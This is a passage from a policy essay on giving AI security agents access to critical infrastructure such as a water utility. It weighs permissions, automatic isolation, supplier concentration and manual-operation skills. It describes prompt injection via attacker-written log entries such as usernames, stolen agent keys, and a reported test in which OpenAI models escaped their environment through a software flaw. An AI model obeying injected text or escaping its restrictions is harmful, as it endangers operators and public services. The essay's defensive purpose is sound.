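| Phishing-resistant login | Makes a stolen password much less useful | None, because the agent has already logged in |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what a stolen account can do | Limit what the misled agent can do |
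| Segmentation | Blocks or slows movement towards the pumps | Works if the agent has no access across the boundary |
| Alarms for bursts of activity | May catch a hurried attack | Unlikely to notice one improper email or order |
| Logs on a separate system | Preserve evidence | Preserve evidence, but the actions may look normal |

Narrow permissions help against both kinds of attack, including when the two combine and an intruder's agent steals the key of the operator's own agent. If the utility had given a maintenance AI a standing login to every pump controller, that AI would be as useful to the intruder as the gateway in Booz Allen's factory.

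CISA could ask every organisation that reports an incident whether the intruder used any of its AI systems, and with which permissions. This would make such attacks easier to count. Victims will not always know, but other operators could learn from those that do whether hidden instructions or stolen agent keys are the more pressing problem, since the two need different remedies.

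## AI in national cyber defence, and the case for wider access

The US government wants infrastructure operators to use AI against these attackers. A defensive AI system may search software for flaws, watch a network for intruders, or disconnect a computer that an intruder seems to control. To watch a network, it has to read a lot of the operator's data, and to disconnect a computer, it needs permission to change a working system. Giving it this access conflicts somewhat with the allied advice to keep an agent's permissions narrow.

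### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance to, among other things, establish or expand federal services that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. The directives and guidance were also to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cyber security tools.

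Where appropriate, these tools can include "covered frontier models", which the NSA's director designates after classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also help the government select which partners get early access, which is partly meant to strengthen infrastructure. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

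Most of this concerns who can access an AI model. Trusted partners get the model first, which gives them a head start on attackers. The order does not specify what a model may access once an operator has it. The hypothetical water utility could get a very capable model through a federal programme and then decide for itself whether to give the model a login to the pumps.

The head start may also be too short for a utility to use. The order sets no minimum length, and a utility that stops its pumps for updates twice a year would wait three months on average to install a fix.

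The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and help distribute fixes. The administration announced it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to S&P Global (2026). This work hardly conflicts with access limits, because an AI model can look for flaws in a copy of a pump controller's software in a laboratory, without a connection to any pump.

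Money and staff are a bigger problem. The order depends on existing funds and requires the budget office to look for grant programmes that could support AI tools for finding flaws. CISA, which is responsible for helping local utilities, is still rebuilding after staffing cuts and has ended six free assessments. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund work by vulnerable groups, including local utilities.

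### Rapid deployment and a warning to chief executives

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, coordinates much of this effort from the White House. At a telecommunications industry event on 29 September, he said the government was working to get models "deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible" so operators could use them to secure their systems. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Cairncross traced the recent work to the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. Cairncross believed the deployment was going well, and his host, the head of the trade group USTelecom, said AI models in infrastructure had become far more effective in six months, but neither gave figures.

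Cairncross also warned chief executives to pay attention to the agents running on their systems and in their supply chains, and to know who has authorisation, what the agents can access and where they are running. This is a fair summary of what an operator needs to know before it installs an agent, but finding it out quickly is difficult. If the maker of the water utility's firewall adds a security agent in a routine update, the utility may have the agent for months before anyone asks what it can change.

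The government is testing its approach in particular sectors. CyberScoop reported in March that Cairncross planned pilots for water in Texas and beef in South Dakota. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that by October his office had one pilot with the Defense Department and CISA on defence infrastructure, and another for rural hospitals. These pilots could supply much of the missing evidence if the government published how many intrusions the AI tools caught, how often they interrupted legitimate work, and what permissions they had.

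Cairncross opposes direct government control of AI, arguing that once the government steps in, it tends to "adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse and would slow innovation. This objection is reasonable when officials choose how companies build models, but much less persuasive against a rule on which equipment an AI agent may switch off at a water plant, where a mistake affects people who had no part in the decision.

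### The case for wider access

The argument for giving defensive AI more access is strongest at small utilities. Suppose a water utility has no security team, and its only IT employee goes home at five. An intruder who breaks in at midnight has until morning before anyone responds, and an AI-run attack may need only minutes or hours. An agent that can respond overnight might be a great improvement, even if it wrongly disconnects an office computer once a month.

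Access limits also restrict defenders but not attackers. An attacker's agent uses any permission it can steal, while a defensive agent that can read only half the network will miss an intruder in the other half. If the defensive agent can see the intruder but cannot disconnect anything, it can only alert someone who may be asleep, and the utility may end up with only a record of the break-in.

Many operators cannot properly monitor their control networks. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are adding security monitoring. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but the allied agencies have also complained about control networks that keep few logs.

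Industry groups want the government to help. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which the OT Cyber Coalition published on 17 November 2026, warns that attackers are using AI to find flaws and compromise devices faster than traditional defences can respond. The coalition had proposed the directive on federal control networks a month earlier. It held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cyber security, and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-enabled defences in control networks, and keeping services running during a disruption.

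The coalition's members have a financial interest in some of this advice. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Leaders Launch Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition* (2022) lists the founders as Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, all of which sell industrial security products. IEEE ComSoc's *U.S. cybersecurity firms seek tech standards to secure critical infrastructure* describes the coalition as a lobbying group. Roundtables are a good way to learn what worries operators, but they can't show that AI defences work. The coalition's advice on surviving a disruption is slightly more credible because it is less likely to lead to software sales.

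Staff shortages are also an argument against relying on AI. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) quotes the security specialist Summer Craze Fowler, who says access to frontier models won't help operators whose staff don't know how to use them. AI models behave unpredictably, so someone has to build predictable controls around them, and Fowler asks who would do that at a local water company. Fowler proposes subsidised tools and a corps of trained defenders.

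A shared team is probably the best option for small utilities. Ten specialists could manage the defensive agents of fifty towns that could not each hire a specialist. But an attacker who broke into the team's systems might then reach all fifty. The team would need a separate login for each utility, and each utility would need to be able to revoke the team's access.

### A defender worth attacking

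A security agent may hold a map of the network, a list of unfixed flaws and a record of normal activity. An intruder who took it over would save weeks of work. If the agent could also isolate equipment, the intruder could use it to stop pumps without hacking their controllers.

A language model that defends a network also has to read text its attackers have written for it, because intruders choose the file names, emails and even the usernames that end up in security logs. Someone could type an instruction into the username box of a login page, fail to log in, and wait for the agent to read the log. A security agent can't ignore messages from strangers, as the utility's scheduling agent could, without failing at its job.

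CyberScoop (2026) reported that in February Alexandra Seymour of Cairncross's office said the US administration wanted rapid use of AI defences without organisations making themselves more vulnerable in the process. Doing both is easier with a tool that searches copies of software than with an agent that has an administrator's login.

A defensive tool can stop a service even when no one is attacking it. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The software had deep access to each computer, which it needed to catch intruders. In Amazon's much smaller Kiro incident, a tool with broad permissions also interrupted a service for hours.

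Many recent attacks also exploited weaknesses that an operator could fix without AI. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the devices should never have been connected to the internet, or had default passwords or no password at all. In September, Cairncross similarly blamed decades of neglected basic security and said AI had brought old problems to the surface (CyberScoop, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). A utility with a default password on its pump controller should change it before buying an AI agent to detect intruders.

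In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate urged care in adopting AI agents for cyber defence, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The models escaped the test environment partly by finding a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software that OpenAI was running, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

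ASD still expects agents to become a "force multiplier" for defenders. Its advice on using them largely follows the May guidance and includes minimum permissions, regular simulated attacks, human approval for high-impact actions, and autonomy that increases in stages.

The OpenAI incident is another reason to be cautious about agents with strong hacking skills. A model that is good at finding an intruder's route through a network may also be good at getting around its own restrictions. A software limit holds only if the software has no flaw that the agent can exploit. A data diode or physical disconnection is a better limit for the most dangerous equipment.

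ASD's recommendations leave open the hard question of how to handle the delay when an agent needs a person's approval. Approval is a good safeguard against the agent's mistakes, but an attack may be over before the person answers. How much this matters depends on what the agent does.

### Watching, proposing and isolating

Suppose the water utility is considering a security agent for its treatment plant. It could let the agent only watch, let it propose changes for a person to approve, or let it isolate equipment by itself.

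| | Watches only | Proposes changes | Isolates equipment by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access it needs | Copies of logs and network traffic | The same, plus a way to send proposals to the operator | The same, plus permission to disconnect devices or links |
| An intruder arrives at midnight | It raises an alarm | The night operator can approve a tested response | It can respond within seconds |
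| It makes a mistake | Staff waste time or miss an intruder | The operator may approve a bad proposal | A pump may lose its connection |
| An attacker takes it over | The attacker reads the logs and silences alarms | The attacker can also try to mislead the operator | The attacker can also disconnect equipment |

An agent that only monitors does not need a route into the plant. The control network can send copies of its logs and traffic out through a data diode, as the December principles recommend for other AI systems. The claim that a tool can't protect what it can't see therefore supports giving the tool more data, but does little to support giving it a login.

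An agent that proposes changes can save a person much of the investigation. According to the *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence*, AI is often most effective in cyber defence when it amplifies the skills of human operators. The water utility may have no security analyst at night, but it has someone in the control room. The agent could show her three signs that an intruder controls the link to the business network and propose one tested response, cutting that link. She can check whether the plant is running normally before she agrees, but she also needs enough training to be able to refuse.

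An agent that isolates equipment on its own is most clearly useful against a fast attack. Whether it should act depends on the probability p that the alert is real, the harm H that isolation would prevent if it is, and the harm C that isolating the device would cause. Isolation is worthwhile on average when p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

In an invented example, if disconnecting an office laptop costs $100 in lost work and could prevent $50,000 of damage, the agent should act when the chance of a real attack is above 0.2%. If disconnecting the chlorine pump's controller costs $20,000 and could prevent the same damage, the chance has to be above 40%. Waiting for a person to check makes it more likely that a disconnection responds to a real attack, because she can rule out some false alarms, but it tends to reduce the damage that disconnecting can prevent, because the intruder keeps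 working in the meantime. The wait is often worthwhile for the controller but rarely for the laptop.

A very low error rate can still be too high for automatic isolation. An agent that checks 200 devices once a minute makes 288,000 checks a day. If it were wrong once in 100,000 checks, it would disconnect about three healthy devices every day, while a real intruder might appear once a year. The utility could require several independent signs of an attack before the agent acts, but this would make the agent slower and cause it to miss some attacks.

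The utility can make automatic isolation safer by narrowing the agent's permissions. It could give the agent a single command that cuts the link between the business and control networks, rather than an administrator's login. The agent could not restore the link, change a setting or disconnect anything else. An attacker who took over the agent could then cut the link but not alter the chlorine dose.

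Some equipment can't be isolated safely. John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, says in *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) that disconnecting some old systems from the rest of the network creates serious operational problems. He thinks the coalition's advice is excellent but 15 or 20 years late, and says such reports often ignore how hard it is to change equipment that supplies power or water.

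Emergencies are another difficulty. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems in infrastructure struggle with cascading failures and with crises unlike those assumed in their training. After a power cut, for example, dozens of the utility's devices might restart at once and send unusual traffic. An agent could mistake this for an attack and disconnect the pumps just as the town needs them. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend letting the AI act alone only within set limits, which they call bounded autonomy.

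The water utility would probably do best to give the agent different permissions in each part of its network. The agent could isolate office computers by itself but only monitor systems inside the plant. It could propose cutting the link between the office and the plant but not cut it by itself, at least until the utility has tested operating without that link. This gives the agent wider access than a strict reading of the allied guidance might allow, but little of the extra access would let it harm the water supply.

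### Dependence on a few suppliers

Even an agent with perfectly chosen permissions can leave an operator worse off if the operator can no longer manage without it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December, argues that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is dealing with the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still have.

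One of their concerns is that a handful of private companies receive most of the investment in AI. In 2024 they had warned that important systems were concentrated in a few cloud companies, and several large cloud outages have since shown the risk.

Access limits do little to prevent many utilities from losing protection at once. Suppose 500 water utilities use security agents based on the same model, and each gives its agent only the permissions it needs. If the model's supplier has an outage, all 500 lose their agents at the same time. If an attacker finds a sentence that makes the model ignore an intruder, it may work at every utility. The federal effort to help small utilities get frontier models could increase this risk, because it will probably offer them models from the same few developers.

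Pendleton and colleagues also point out that the power grid increasingly relies on AI, while AI relies on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. After a large blackout, a power company might want an AI system to help restore supply, but the data centre running it might have no electricity. Data centres have backup generators, but their telephone and internet links to the company could fail first.

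A second supplier helps only if its product uses a different model in a different data centre, and a small utility may not be able to pay for both. A cheaper precaution is to keep conventional firewall rules and alarms working without the AI. They would catch fewer intruders but would not all fail for the same reason as the agent. The utility could also keep a smaller model on its own computers for the most important checks.

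### Running the plant by hand

The other concern in the Carnegie paper is the loss of human labour. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace workers, which leaves fewer chances for people to intervene in time or reverse a decision. Requiring a person to approve dangerous actions gives little protection if the staff on shift no longer know how to run the plant.

Many operators may already struggle to operate through a long disruption. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cyber security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The OT Cyber Coalition cites this figure, and The IT Nerd reports it. Attackers can cause disruptions longer than 48 hours. In 2026, they shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days.

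The survey shows that many operators have little to fall back on if they become more dependent on AI. The figure does not mean that services would fail at the other 85% after two days, because "fully" is a demanding standard, and a water utility that could supply every home at lower pressure might have answered no. The respondents were also judging their own organisations, and someone who has never tried to run a plant by hand for three days may be too optimistic. A single survey also does not show that AI caused the problem, since automation was replacing manual work long before operators had AI agents.

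The survey also matters for defensive agents, because an agent that isolates a plant's control network protects the plant only if staff can keep the plant running in isolation. A utility with better manual skills can therefore safely give its AI more freedom. If it can manage for a week, it can let the agent cut the link at the first strong sign of an intruder, but a utility that can manage for only six hours has to be much more careful.

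Those skills are easy to lose and slow to replace. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) warns that if governments or employers assume permanent automation is close, the training and careers that produce essential workers could collapse. A water utility might let an AI system take over the routine work of its junior operators and keep two experienced people for emergencies. This would work well until those two retired and no one had the years of experience needed to replace them.

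A reserve of trained workers costs money even in years without an emergency, so a utility's managers will be tempted to cut it. Regulators could make such cuts harder by requiring a minimum number of people on each shift who have recently run the plant by hand. Small utilities could share a reserve, although a regional attack might leave several of them needing the same people at once.

A practice drill is the cheapest way to find out how long an operator could last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on operators with few security resources, suggests a "Day Without Internet" in which staff run the service manually. The water utility could hold such a drill on a mild weekday with extra staff on site, then extend it to a night and eventually to 48 hours. Some of the problems it found would probably be mundane, such as a valve that nobody had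 turned by hand in years or a telephone list stored only in the cloud.
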